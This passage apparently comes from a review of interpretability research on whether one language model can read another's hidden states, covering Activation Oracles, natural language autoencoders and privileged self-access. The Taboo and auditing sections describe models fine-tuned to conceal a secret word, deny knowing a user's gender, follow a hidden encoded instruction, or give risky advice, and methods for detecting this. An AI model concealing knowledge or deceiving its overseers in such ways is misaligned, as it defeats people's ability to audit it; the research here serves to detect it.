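which gives $q \approx 0.17$, or about one fact in six. This is probably an underestimate of what the states contained, since 160 examples are very few for fitting a classifier on 4,096 numbers. On the other hand, random guessing is a weak baseline if some answers are more common than others. Probes trained on an unmodified Llama's states for the same names would be a stricter one, because they could only exploit such imbalances or accidental patterns in the names.

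We can use this estimate to check whether the comparison between the two trained-reader cases was sensitive enough. If the reader could extract one fact in six, as the probe did, and guessed the rest with 37% accuracy, it should score about 48% when the source has learned the facts, but it scored 35%. With 40 people and six attributes, a difference of that size would rarely be hidden by chance. The Patchscopes reader seems to have failed to extract information in the state that a simple classifier could use.

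The probe, though, had the advantage of training on the source's own states with the correct labels, so it learned which direction in that model stands for Veloria. The untrained reader had no chance to learn this. The reader trained on 160 people learned the facts as text, and may not store them along the same directions as the source. A probe can therefore succeed where a reader fails because the information lies along a direction unfamiliar to the reader. A small map trained on the source's states for some of the people, and tested on others, might close the gap, but we can't tell from the PersonaQA scores alone.

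A final experiment suggests that a reader isn't entirely limited to its own knowledge. The prompt gave a person's country, sport, food and other attributes from the shuffled facts and ended with "Their name is", so the source had to work out the name. The researchers copied the state at each layer from 20 to 31 into the same layer of the reader and counted how often the output contained any part of the right name.

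When both source and reader had learned only the stereotyped facts, the score was zero, so the description and the reader's habits were not enough to produce the correct name. When both had learned the shuffled facts, the score was between 24% and 26%. When the source had learned the shuffled facts and the reader only the stereotypes, the score rose from 3% at layer 20 to 14% at layers 30 and 31. That reader had never learned who matched the description, so the information must have come from the source.

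Li and colleagues play this result down because the source was already about to output the first name, and the last few layers of the reader do little more than complete the source's output, much as the logit lens would. The same reader never produced a correct full name, because it had to supply the surname itself. Even so, a fact that only the source had learned did pass into another model without a map. This was easier than reading Veloria from "My name is Gravos Brixuna" because the source had already turned the fact into the word it was about to output, and the reader had learned all 72 names in its own training. When a secret is an ordinary word, the reader has also learned that word in training, and Anthropic's readers can recover some of the secret words that researchers trained into fine-tuned models.

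## Fine-tuned models read by a reader trained on their parent

A fine-tuned model and its parent are probably the easiest pair for cross-model reading. Fine-tuning can add facts the parent never learned, but it starts from the parent's weights and therefore from the same coordinates for hidden states. If shared coordinates are enough for reading, a reader trained only on the parent's hidden states should also work on the fine-tuned model's without a map between the two, but in the PersonaQA tests it mostly didn't. Readers with more training do better, at least when the hidden fact is an ordinary word.

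### Activation Oracles

An Activation Oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about hidden states inserted into it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues introduced the method in *Activation Oracles* (December 2025), extending LatentQA with larger and more varied training data. They built oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. For the three open models, the oracle is the parent plus a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. Switching off the adapter restores the parent, whose states the oracle learns to read.

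The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, a row of question marks as placeholders, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, each placeholder's state $h_i$ becomes

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

where $v_i$ is the source state. The formula keeps only the direction of $v_i$ and gives it the length of the placeholder's own state, so nobody has to search for a good scale. The team adds the source state instead of overwriting the placeholder because, when they overwrote it at this layer, the placeholder's own state grew about 100,000-fold during training.

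The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

- In 600,000 examples, the oracle receives states from web text or chats and predicts the tokens just before or just after them.
- Another 336,000 are yes/no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a statement is true.
- The remaining 64,000 are LatentQA's questions about system prompts.

All the hidden states come from the parent, at 25%, 50% and 75% of its depth. In about 300,000 of the examples, the oracle has to produce the preceding tokens, which trains it directly to recover text from hidden states.

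The main test uses 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to play the game Taboo. Each copy gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without ever stating it. The word never appears in the fine-tuning data, and 90% of that data is ordinary chat, which should keep the secret from being unnaturally easy to read. The researchers demanded the word from each copy, collected the hidden states for the demand, and asked the oracle what the secret word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, which was based on the logit lens.

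The choice of token mattered about as much as the training data. An oracle trained only on LatentQA's questions scored 4.4% when given the states of the whole prompt, but 21.6% when given only the state of the token that opens the assistant's turn. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report 46.6% with a single state in a different set-up in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They also sampled ten answers per item and kept only the items on which at least eight answers agreed, which left 19.4% of the items, with 94.3% of the answers correct.

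Karvonen and colleagues tested two other kinds of secret. In one, a fine-tuned Gemma had learned to assume the user's gender but deny knowing it, and the oracle named the gender 97% of the time. In the other, a fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B followed a hidden instruction written in base64, a text encoding. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, against 52% for the best interpretability baseline. This is the weakest of the three tests, because the encoded instruction is in the prompt, and a large model that recovered the prompt might decode it on its own. A simpler method, which needs no hidden states, is to have the fine-tuned model continue a user message that begins "The secret is..." The oracles matched or beat such prompting methods on only two of the three tasks.

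### PersonaQA with a better-trained reader

The same paper partly addresses the PersonaQA failures. The original data were not public, so the team built its own version with 100 invented people and 50,000 biographies and interviews, using only the shuffled facts. The source model again processed "My name is" followed by a name, and the oracle received the hidden states of all the tokens. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained reader to about 14% with one trained on the full training set. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

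Often only three to five of the 100 people shared an answer, so a reader that always gave the same answer would usually score about 3% to 5%. The trained oracles scored higher, but part of their gain may come from giving more direct answers. A useful control would be to have the same oracle read the unmodified parent's states for the same names, and score its answers against the shuffled facts. Millicent Li and colleagues ran a similar control for Patchscopes. The 35% for Claude is harder to dismiss, but it barely changed with different training data, and the team doesn't know why Claude did so much better.

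The fine-tuned source models had learned their facts in a fragile way, answering over 80% of direct open questions correctly but only about 55% of yes/no questions, which is close to guessing. On the yes/no questions, the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than the sources. Karvonen and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that the oracles may reach information that the source uses poorly in some formats. If so, a different model reported the source's facts better than the source could, the opposite of what we would expect from self-specific access. But fine-tuning on biographies may simply have made the sources worse at yes/no questions.

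The team did not test the fantasy version, so its zero scores remain unexplained. In the shuffled version, every answer is a word the parent model had already learned.

### Natural language autoencoders

An Activation Oracle needs a question and, during training, a correct answer. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, avoids both by training two models together. The *verbalizer* receives a hidden state $z$ and writes a short description, typically about 130 tokens long. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to rebuild the state as $\hat{z}$. Both learn from the same score:

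$$r = -2\,(1 - \cos(z, \hat{z}))$$

The score is 0 when the rebuilt state points in the same direction as the original and $-2$ when the two are perpendicular. A description therefore scores well if it contains whatever the reconstructor needs to recover that direction.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, point out that a verbalizer could satisfy the objective by copying out the passage that produced the state. Their own NLAs also start from text. Before the joint training, another language model reads the passage and lists the two or three features most useful for predicting the next word, and the verbalizer learns to imitate these lists.

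In one experiment, a reconstructor given the last 12 tokens of the passage instead of a description explained 64% of the variance in the hidden states, compared with about 80% for an NLA that read the states of 12 consecutive tokens. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a description contains anything beyond the text.

### How far fine-tuning moves a hidden state

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether a natural language autoencoder (NLA) trained on one model works on fine-tuned copies of that model. They used published NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B, and 20 Taboo copies of each model.

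They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the states, which Millicent Li and colleagues did not report for PersonaQA. The *activation shift* compares the copy's state with the parent's on the same token of the same text:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(h_{\text{copy}},\, h_{\text{parent}})}{\sigma^2}$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between the two states after both are rescaled to the same length, and $\sigma^2$ is the spread of the parent's states across neutral prompts. A shift of 1 means fine-tuning moved a state about as far as a typical neutral state lies from the parent's average. The table gives the median shift for the Taboo copies and the mean change in the fraction of variance that the NLA's reconstruction explains.

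| Parent | Shift, neutral prompts | Shift, Taboo prompts | Change in variance explained, neutral | Change in variance explained, Taboo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.088 | 0.300 | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.097 | 0.263 | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.101 | 0.516 | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.177 | 0.720 | −0.075 | −0.309 |

These shifts are far smaller than a random rotation of the parent's coordinates would produce. With the rescaling used here, the MSE equals $2(1 - \cos)$, so a random rotation would make it about 2. Since $\sigma^2$ can't exceed 1 for rescaled states, the shift would be at least about 2. The observed medians run from 0.09 to 0.72, so light fine-tuning seems to leave the parent's coordinates largely intact. Some of the larger shift on Taboo prompts is presumably new content, because a model trained to hide "moon" should be in a different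 state from its parent when someone asks for the word.

An NLA that rebuilt the parent's state perfectly but missed everything that fine-tuning had changed would still explain $1 - \text{shift}$ of the variance, or about 90% on neutral prompts for Qwen and Gemma. High reconstruction scores on those prompts therefore show that the fine-tuned copy resembles its parent, but they are weak evidence that the reader picks up what the copy has learned.

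Llama is the clear exception. Its NLA was less accurate on every Taboo copy than on the original Llama, by 0.24 to 0.39 on Taboo prompts, and it lost more accuracy for a given shift than the other NLAs did. But it started from a higher accuracy, so it was still about as accurate on the copies as Qwen's NLA was on the original Qwen.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tried the Qwen NLA on Qwen2.5-Coder, a more heavily fine-tuned model, and reconstruction was too poor for the NLA to be usable. Qwen2.5-Coder and the chat model on which the NLA was trained both started from the same base model, but Qwen2.5-Coder was then trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code. Its hidden states may encode the same information along different axes, or they may contain information the NLA never learned to describe. Fitting a small map between the two models' hidden states would help distinguish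 these explanations.

### One text and three secret words

The secret words can show whether the reader recovers facts that only the copy learned in fine-tuning, which reconstruction can't. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same four published NLAs to 12 Taboo copies, made by fine-tuning each of the four parents separately to hide "moon", "ship" and "snow". The verbalizers had no further training.

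The three copies of each parent received the same prompts, so the researchers could compare descriptions of the same token in the same text across the three copies. None of the four prompts that ask for the secret contains any of the words. The table shows how often a description named the copy's own word and how often it named either of the other two.

| Parent | Own word | Another copy's word |
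|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.5% | 0.3% |

At one token of a prompt asking for the secret word, the Gemma 12B verbalizer described moon trivia for one copy, word associations with "ship" for another, and snow and weather vocabulary for the third. All three descriptions also mentioned a quiz or word puzzle, which the verbalizer could have inferred from the prompt.

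Text inversion can't explain the difference. If a description depended on the hidden state only through the text that the reader recovers from it, the chance of naming "moon" would be the same for all three copies:

$$P(\text{moon} \mid \text{text}, \text{moon copy}) = P(\text{moon} \mid \text{text}, \text{ship copy}) = P(\text{moon} \mid \text{text}, \text{snow copy})$$

For the Gemma and Llama copies, the actual rates differ by a factor of 50 or more. Knowledge overlap can't explain this either. The verbalizer has the word "moon" from the parent's training, but that training doesn't include which copy hides it, so that information has to come from the source's hidden state.

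The same reasoning applies to the Activation Oracle's 21%. For any one prompt, a reader that used only the text would give the same answers for all 20 copies. If it named one word each time, it would be right at most 5% of the time on average.

A model can therefore recover a fact that only another model has learned by reading that model's hidden states, without a map between the two models. This doesn't require any special access a model may have to its own states, although the result doesn't rule out such access. No one in these studies had a Taboo copy read its own states, and it would make a poor reader anyway because it was trained never to say the secret word.

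The test covers only three common nouns and a few prompts, so its thousands of token positions are far from independent. The secret is also not privileged in Millicent Li's sense, because a Taboo model gives hints and a person could work out the word by playing the game. But the word can be read from the hidden states while the model is still processing the question, before it has given any hint in that conversation.

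### Reading the difference between two models

If the coordinates match, a researcher can also subtract the parent's hidden state from the fine-tuned copy's and have the reader describe the difference. Most of what both models encode about the text should cancel, leaving mainly what fine-tuning changed. For the rotated twin, whose coordinates don't match, the subtraction would give $Rh - h$, which has no useful meaning.

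Blasi Núñez and colleagues did this for all the Taboo copies, using neutral prompts that never mention the game. For most copies, the descriptions included the copy's own word much more often than the other copies' words. The results were strongest at positions before the user's message, in the system prompt and the tokens that mark the turns. The states at those positions don't depend on what the user asks, so the word can be read before the model processes any question. Within the user's message, the chance that at least one of four descriptions included the word was mostly below 30%.

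The verbalizers had been trained on whole states, not differences, and further training on differences helped. The researchers rewarded the Qwen verbalizer for naming the secret words of six Taboo copies and the answers to word analogies. On seven copies it had never seen, it then named the right word 35.8% of the time, up from 9.2%, and named most other copies' words less than 2% of the time. Gemma 12B's verbalizer improved only from 5.9% to 10.0%, and it still failed to find words it had almost never found before. One difference is that Gemma's training data came from a token before the user's message, where the state is the same for every prompt, so the data was much less varied.

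The analogies test whether readers respond to directions in general. For "man is to king as woman is to queen", the researchers added the states for "king" and "woman", subtracted the state for "man", and checked whether the description mentioned "queen". Across four models and about 30,000 combinations, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the missing word when the states came from the words themselves. They almost never named the subtracted word. In cases where the state for the third word alone never led to the answer, the combined vector still did in 77% to 82% of descriptions. No model had produced these combined vectors in an ordinary run. A reader that responds to directions can handle them, but reusing the circuits that produced a state would not obviously help when no circuit produced it.

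Trained readers aren't always better than untrained ones at finding what fine-tuning changed. In another test, an auditing agent had to work out what three fine-tuned copies of Qwen had learned. One had learned to give risky financial advice, one bad medical advice and one dangerous sports tips. On a scale from 1 to 5, the agent averaged 3.55 with a method that combines untrained Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering. It averaged 3.18 with an Activation Oracle, 2.67 with an NLA, and 1.80 when it could only question the models. The NLA usually described the text's genre first and then mentioned the topic in passing, and the agent tended to take the genre as the main finding.

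### Habits the reader inherits from the parent

The differences also showed some biases in the readers. The verbalizers output "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for nearly every copy, whatever its secret was. High scores on the copies that did hide "book" and "song" are therefore little evidence that the verbalizers detected the secret.

These readers start from the parent's weights and so inherit its associations. When a hidden state is ambiguous, the reader may guess what the parent would have said. If fine-tuning did not change that association, the guess will usually match the fine-tuned model's behaviour and look like a successful reading. Otherwise, the reader may report the parent's association, as the PersonaQA readers did when they named a stereotyped country. A reader from an unrelated model family would have different associations, but it would need a map or an adapter.

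An oracle's default answers can hide information as well as add false information. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, an oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But ranking the same examples by how strongly the oracle preferred "Yes" to "No" gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.83. Some of the near-chance results in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* may therefore reflect the oracle's threshold for saying "Yes" more than what it can read.

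A description can also be about the right state and still be wrong in its details. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used an NLA's own reconstructor to compare descriptions with the original hidden state. The true description came closer than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It came closer than a version of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points and chance at 50%. The test covers one NLA and only 35 altered descriptions. Still, the training never compares a true description with a false one, so it does little to make the verbalizer get every detail right.

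Text inversion also remains a problem for Activation Oracles outside the Taboo tests, and Bauer and colleagues describe it as a major frustration in evaluating them. To try to reduce it, they trained on new questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which split a model's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part. Each question was meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausible to answer from its hidden states. Replacing LatentQA with these questions raised the score on their set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and their full set of changes raised it to 0.435.

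Whether a question is hard to answer from the text depends on which model reads it. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests on authors, Qwen3-8B named a writer's native language more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own states than from the essay itself, but Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the essay alone. The Taboo test avoids this difficulty by holding the text fixed and changing the source model. An auditor usually has only one fine-tuned model, but often has its parent too, and can run the reader on both with the same text. If the reader gives the same answer for the parent, the answer probably has little to do with what the model learned in fine-tuning.

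## Several models trained to explain Llama 3.1 8B: the case for privileged access

A reader trained on the parent model can read the parent's fine-tuned copies, but those studies didn't test whether an unrelated model would have done worse with the same training. Belinda Li and colleagues made that comparison by training five models to describe directions in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and scoring them on the same test. Their Privileged Access Hypothesis predicts that Llama 3.1 8B should be the best reader of its own hidden states. It beat the unrelated model, Qwen3 8B, but a sibling model did as well as Llama 3.1 8B. A much larger Llama also improved a great deal when the researchers aligned its coordinates with those of Llama 3.1 8B before training.

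### Directions from a sparse autoencoder

A hidden state usually encodes many things at once, so there is no single correct description to train a reader on. Belinda Li and colleagues therefore trained their readers on single directions found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE has an encoder, which turns a hidden state $h$ into a long list of numbers $z$, and a decoder matrix $D$, which tries to rebuild $h$ from that list. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* sets out, the standard version minimises

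$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

averaged over many hidden states. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sum of the absolute values in $z$, and it pushes most of them to zero. Each hidden state then becomes a weighted sum of a few columns of $D$, and each column is a direction in the residual stream. If one column gets a large weight on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" and almost none on other words, it probably stands for city names.

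The SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B have about 131,000 directions per layer, 32 times the number of dimensions in the hidden state. Neuronpedia, a public database, has a short description of each direction, which a language model wrote based on texts where the direction was active.

These test items largely avoid the two rival explanations. A direction doesn't come from any one text, so there is no input text for the reader model to recover. The descriptions are about things like city names or phrases of comparison, which every model in the study has learned about.

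### How the readers learned to describe a direction

Each reader received the direction $v$ at its embedding layer, in the position of an ordinary token, with a prompt such as "What does $v$ mean at layer 12?". From this input, it learned to produce Neuronpedia's description of $v$. The full training set had roughly 4 million directions. The researchers trained all the weights of the four smaller readers but used LoRA for Llama 3.1 70B, so they also trained a LoRA version of the Llama 3.1 8B reader for comparison.

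None of these readers is strictly the source model. Training changes the reader's weights while the source stays fixed, so even the Llama 3.1 8B reader is a fine-tuned copy of the model it describes. Belinda Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say they use "self-explaining" loosely.

The 70B model has hidden states of 8,192 numbers, twice as many as the source, so it needs a map. The researchers gave it a linear projection $\Pi_\ell$ for each source layer $\ell$ and trained the projections together with the reader, to minimise

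$$-\log p(E \mid \Pi_\ell v, \ell)$$

where $E$ is the correct description. They did this twice. In one version the projections started out random. In the other, the researchers first fitted them on web text, so that a projected source state came close to the 70B model's own state for the same token.

It isn't clear whether Qwen had a projection. The main text lists it among the models whose hidden states differ in width from the source's, but the appendix gives both widths as 4,096. Either way, Qwen did not start from a fitted map.

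### The scores

The researchers held out 1,550 SAE directions for testing and scored the descriptions in two ways. In one, GPT-4.1-mini rated how closely a description matched Neuronpedia's. In the other, a language model called a simulator used the description to predict how active the direction $v$ would be on each token of some texts. The simulator score is the correlation between those predictions and the actual activity, $\langle h_t, v \rangle$, where $h_t$ is the source's state at token $t$.

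The simulator doesn't need a reference description, so it can also score vectors that Neuronpedia doesn't cover. The researchers used it for complete hidden states from web text, and for the difference between the hidden states of two sentences that vary in one respect, such as whether they are about Paris or Rome. The readers had not been trained on either kind of vector. All scores are out of 100, with standard errors of 1 point or less.

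| Reader | SAE directions, judge | SAE directions, simulator | Full hidden states | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 76.0 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, LoRA, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
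| Llama 3.1 70B, LoRA, fitted projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained (SelfIE) | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Nearest direction in the training set | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

The SelfIE row takes the best of five scales for each vector, so it is an upper bound. The last row copies the description of the most similar direction in the training set, without using a language model.

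The judge's scores are probably too low for all the trained readers. In one check, the researchers examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero, and only about 27 were clear mistakes by the reader. In more than 40 cases, Neuronpedia's description was at fault. For example, one direction responds to "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia describes it as technical terms related to computation, while the trained reader described it as phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts. Because the highest score achievable in practice is well below 100, the first column could hide small differences between the best readers, a problem the simulator doesn't have.

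### The sibling and the 70B model

Llama 3 8B ties with the source, scoring within about a point of it on all four measures. If a model could read its own states in a way that no other model can, the source should have beaten Llama 3 8B.

However, the two models are very closely related: on the same text, their hidden states have a similarity of 97% without any map. Two training runs from different random starting weights would be unlikely to agree this closely, so the models probably share much of their training. If so, the sibling has most of the source's circuits as well as its coordinates. If a model puts a state into words by reusing the circuits that produced it, the sibling could do the same. The tie therefore counts against access that only the source itself has, but it doesn't show whether shared coordinates or shared circuits are responsible.

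The 70B model is a better test of the coordinates explanation, because its two versions have the same circuits and knowledge and differ only in their starting projection. With a random projection, the 70B model trails the LoRA version of Llama 3.1 8B by 12.1 points on the judge's score. With a fitted one it trails by 1.9, so alignment removed 84% of the gap. It removed 56% of the gap on full hidden states and 39% on differences. This is the study's strongest evidence for the coordinates explanation, because changing the coordinates raised the score.

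Starting the projection from random values may exaggerate the effect. LoRA adds only a low-rank correction, so training can change the projection along a limited number of directions. A random projection therefore stays mostly random, and the 70B model has to learn to read scrambled vectors. Training the whole projection might have let it catch up further.

A gap of about 17 points remains on full hidden states even with the fitted projection. Privileged access could explain it, but so could a poor projection. After projection, the similarity between the source's states and the 70B model's is only 21%. The formula for fitting the projection also uses the same layer number for both models. If the researchers followed it literally, they matched layer 16 of 32 in the source with layer 16 of 80 in the larger model. Layers usually correspond best at similar relative depths, so a better projection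 may well exist.

### Why Qwen's gap has no single cause

Qwen trails the source by 6 points on the judge's score and by 29 on full hidden states. It differs from the source in its coordinates, tokenizer, training data and number of layers, and it may also be worse at this kind of description. The researchers didn't train Qwen to describe its own SAE directions, which would have shown how good a reader it is in general, and they didn't give it a fitted map. Its score lies between those of the two 70B readers on all four measures, so a bad starting map alone could plausibly explain a gap this large.

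Qwen did poorly on full hidden states. Llama 3.1 8B, with no training for this task, scored 43.3, about twice as much as Qwen after millions of training examples. Copying the description of the nearest training direction scored 38.9. Qwen had seen those descriptions in training, so it must have had trouble with the new type of vector. A full hidden state is a sum of many directions, and Qwen had learned to respond only to one direction at a time. Llama's layers process such sums every time the model runs. Vector length may also matter, since full states can differ in length from the training directions.

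### How quickly each reader learned

Belinda Li and colleagues also trained the readers on smaller samples. With 1,024 directions per layer, or 0.8% of the data, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final judge score (about 54 points) and Qwen reached 35% of its own (about 25 points). The nearest-direction method scored 58.5 with all the data, so Llama came close to it with less than a hundredth as many examples.

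We would expect this if Qwen first had to learn a translation. If it had a separate map for each layer, 1,024 vectors could cover at most a quarter of the 4,096 dimensions each map must handle. With the full training set, the gap on SAE directions fell from about 30 points to 6. On full hidden states it fell only from about 35 to 29, which suggests that more examples of single directions did little to help Qwen explain whole states.

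The researchers present data efficiency as a practical benefit of privileged access. The benefit is real whatever its cause, so anyone training a model to explain Llama 3.1 8B should start from Llama 3.1 8B itself or a close relative.

### Similarity as a measure of privileged access

Belinda Li and colleagues measured how similar the readers' hidden states were to the source's in two ways. They took the dot product of the two models' states at the same layer and token. They also recorded how active each of the source's SAE directions was on each token in both models, and correlated the two patterns.

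| Reader | Dot-product similarity | Similarity of activity patterns | Score on full hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 94% | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 85% | 89% | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, fitted projection | 21% | 54% | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 21.1 |

Models whose hidden states were more similar to Llama 3.1 8B's were better at explaining them. But the comparison includes only four models, and the similar ones also share a family, a tokenizer and training text with Llama 3.1 8B, so the correlation adds little to the experiment with the 70B projections.

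Both measures compare states along the source's own axes, so a copy of the source with rotated coordinates would also score about zero, despite containing the same information. Qwen's 0.1% therefore shows that its axes are unrelated to Llama's, but doesn't show that it represents text differently. Wolfram and Schein, whose measure ignores rotations, found that models from different companies have a lot in common.

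Coordinates also seem to matter within the source model. In early experiments, the reader models did poorly at explaining directions from components other than the residual stream. The researchers suspect that a vector has to go into the same type of location it came from. Special access to one's own computation would presumably extend to those other components too. Removing the layer number from the prompt made little difference, and 77% of the words in the descriptions stayed the same, as we would expect if the layers share a coordinate system.

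### Gemma, where another model did better

A smaller replication used Gemma 2 9B as the source. Gemma's explanations of itself scored 43.5 with the judge, and Llama 3.1 8B's explanations of Gemma scored 34.5, barely above the 33 from copying the nearest direction. But the chat version, Gemma 2 9B Instruct, scored 57.1.

The hypothesis, taken literally, fails here, because the chat version of Gemma explained Gemma's directions 14 points better than Gemma did. The researchers attribute this to abilities the chat version gained from instruction tuning, and they treat it as a "self-adjacent" model. That is reasonable, but it means that skill at writing descriptions can matter more than being the model the directions came from. The chat version of Llama had no such advantage in the main experiment, so the effect is hard to predict from one model family to another.

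### Predicting what a patched state will do

The other two tasks concern the source's behaviour. In the first, the source model answers a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" by choosing from five options. The researchers replace its hidden states for one token, across a quarter of its layers, with an average state from the matching prompt about Rome. The reader sees the prompt and the inserted vector and predicts whether the source's answer will change, and to what.

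In the second task, *input ablation*, the source answers a multiple-choice question with a hint, and the reader predicts what would happen without the hint. The reader receives only the question and the hint, with no hidden state.

Both tasks test all four source-reader combinations of Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, so averaging over the two models cancels out simple differences in ability. The table shows the percentage of predictions that were completely correct.

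| Task | Source | Source explains itself | Other model explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Qwen3 8B | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Patching | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 41.7 |
| Removing the hint | Qwen3 8B | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Removing the hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 56.7 |

The same-model advantage appears in both directions on both tasks. It averages 8 points for patching and 16 for the hints.

Another control suggests that most of each model's advantage in the patching experiment comes from predicting how the source will respond to the text, rather than from reading its hidden states. The researchers retrained the readers without the inserted vector. Qwen still predicted its own answers 59.9% of the time, and Llama 45.2%. Both figures are higher than the other model achieved on the same answers with the vector. The vector adds only 3 or 4 points, and more than half of each model's advantage over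 the other reader remains without it.

### A task with no hidden state to read

The input-ablation task isolates that ability. The reader gets only text, so a mismatch between the two models' coordinates cannot explain why Qwen scores 83.4 on itself and Llama only 58.1 on Qwen.

The answer format suggests a simpler reason. The reader has to say whether the source's answer would change without the hint, and which letter the source would then choose. Qwen can find that letter by answering the question. Llama has to guess what Qwen would say, including where Qwen would go wrong. From about 12,600 training examples, Llama can learn how easily a hint sways Qwen, but not which new questions Qwen will get wrong. Scored only on the letter, Qwen gets 90.6 on itself and Llama scores 71.6 on Qwen. A useful baseline would be how often the two models choose the same letter without a hint, but the researchers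 don't report it.

This is *self-simulation*, in which the reader works out what it would answer and reports that, without needing any insight into how the answer came about. A rotated copy of Qwen gives the same answers as Qwen to every question, so it should do as well here, although it would fail to read Qwen's hidden states without a map. The same-model advantage in this task therefore has a different cause from the one in describing SAE directions, and the two shouldn't count as repeated evidence for one ability.

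A model still has to be trained to apply self-simulation to such questions. Before training, Qwen got only 8.9% of these predictions right, and it predicted that its answer would change in only 8.6% of cases.

The sizes of the two gaps are not comparable because the hints differ. Qwen's hint was "The answer is B", while Llama's was "The answer to the previous, unrelated question was B". The researchers chose the wording so that each source would change its answer on some questions and keep it on others. In the test set, Qwen changed its answer on two thirds of the questions and Llama on just over a third.

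### Later tests of self-prediction

Other researchers have since run comparisons without hidden states, with mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) again used Qwen3 8B, along with the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Each model learned to judge claims about its own and the other's behaviour, and the two did equally well. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage when Llama and Qwen explained each other, and concluded that the explainer's general capability matters at least as much as whether it is explaining itself.

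The results may differ from those on the hint task because the questions are different. A model can often judge a yes/no claim about another model by learning from examples how that model tends to behave, but it can't learn from them which letter the other model will choose on a new question.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found an advantage without any training. It measured how much a model's explanation of an answer helps other models predict what that model will do next. The predictions got worse when the explanation came instead from a model of another family that had given the same answer, even a stronger one. This may be self-simulation again. Two models that agree on one question can still differ on related ones, and each will tend to give reasons that fit its own answers.

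### A setting that models cannot report

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a model has privileged access to its own *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each next word. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan had reported that a model could write a sentence and then correctly tell whether its temperature was high or low, and they counted this as a lightweight form of introspection.

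Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models for factual, neutral or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Whatever their actual temperature, the models nearly always said it was high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one. They also judged the temperature behind their own sentences no better than that behind other models' sentences.

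This rules out one seemingly impressive case of self-knowledge, but it is weak evidence about hidden states. A model's temperature takes effect after the last layer, when the software picks a word from the probabilities. It affects the hidden states only through the words already chosen, which any reader can see. No kind of reader did better than chance either, and this floor effect left little room for an advantage to show.

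### The objection that the pattern follows from the architecture

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model's ability to explain its own internals better than other models can does not show that it has privileged access to them. In their view, this advantage is to be expected from the architecture, since "a model's forward pass operates in its own representational space by construction", while another model needs an extra alignment step.

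For SAE directions, the evidence supports using one model to read another's hidden states. A sibling model with nearly the same representation space does about as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself, and a map fitted in advance closes most of the gap between the 70B model and the 8B.

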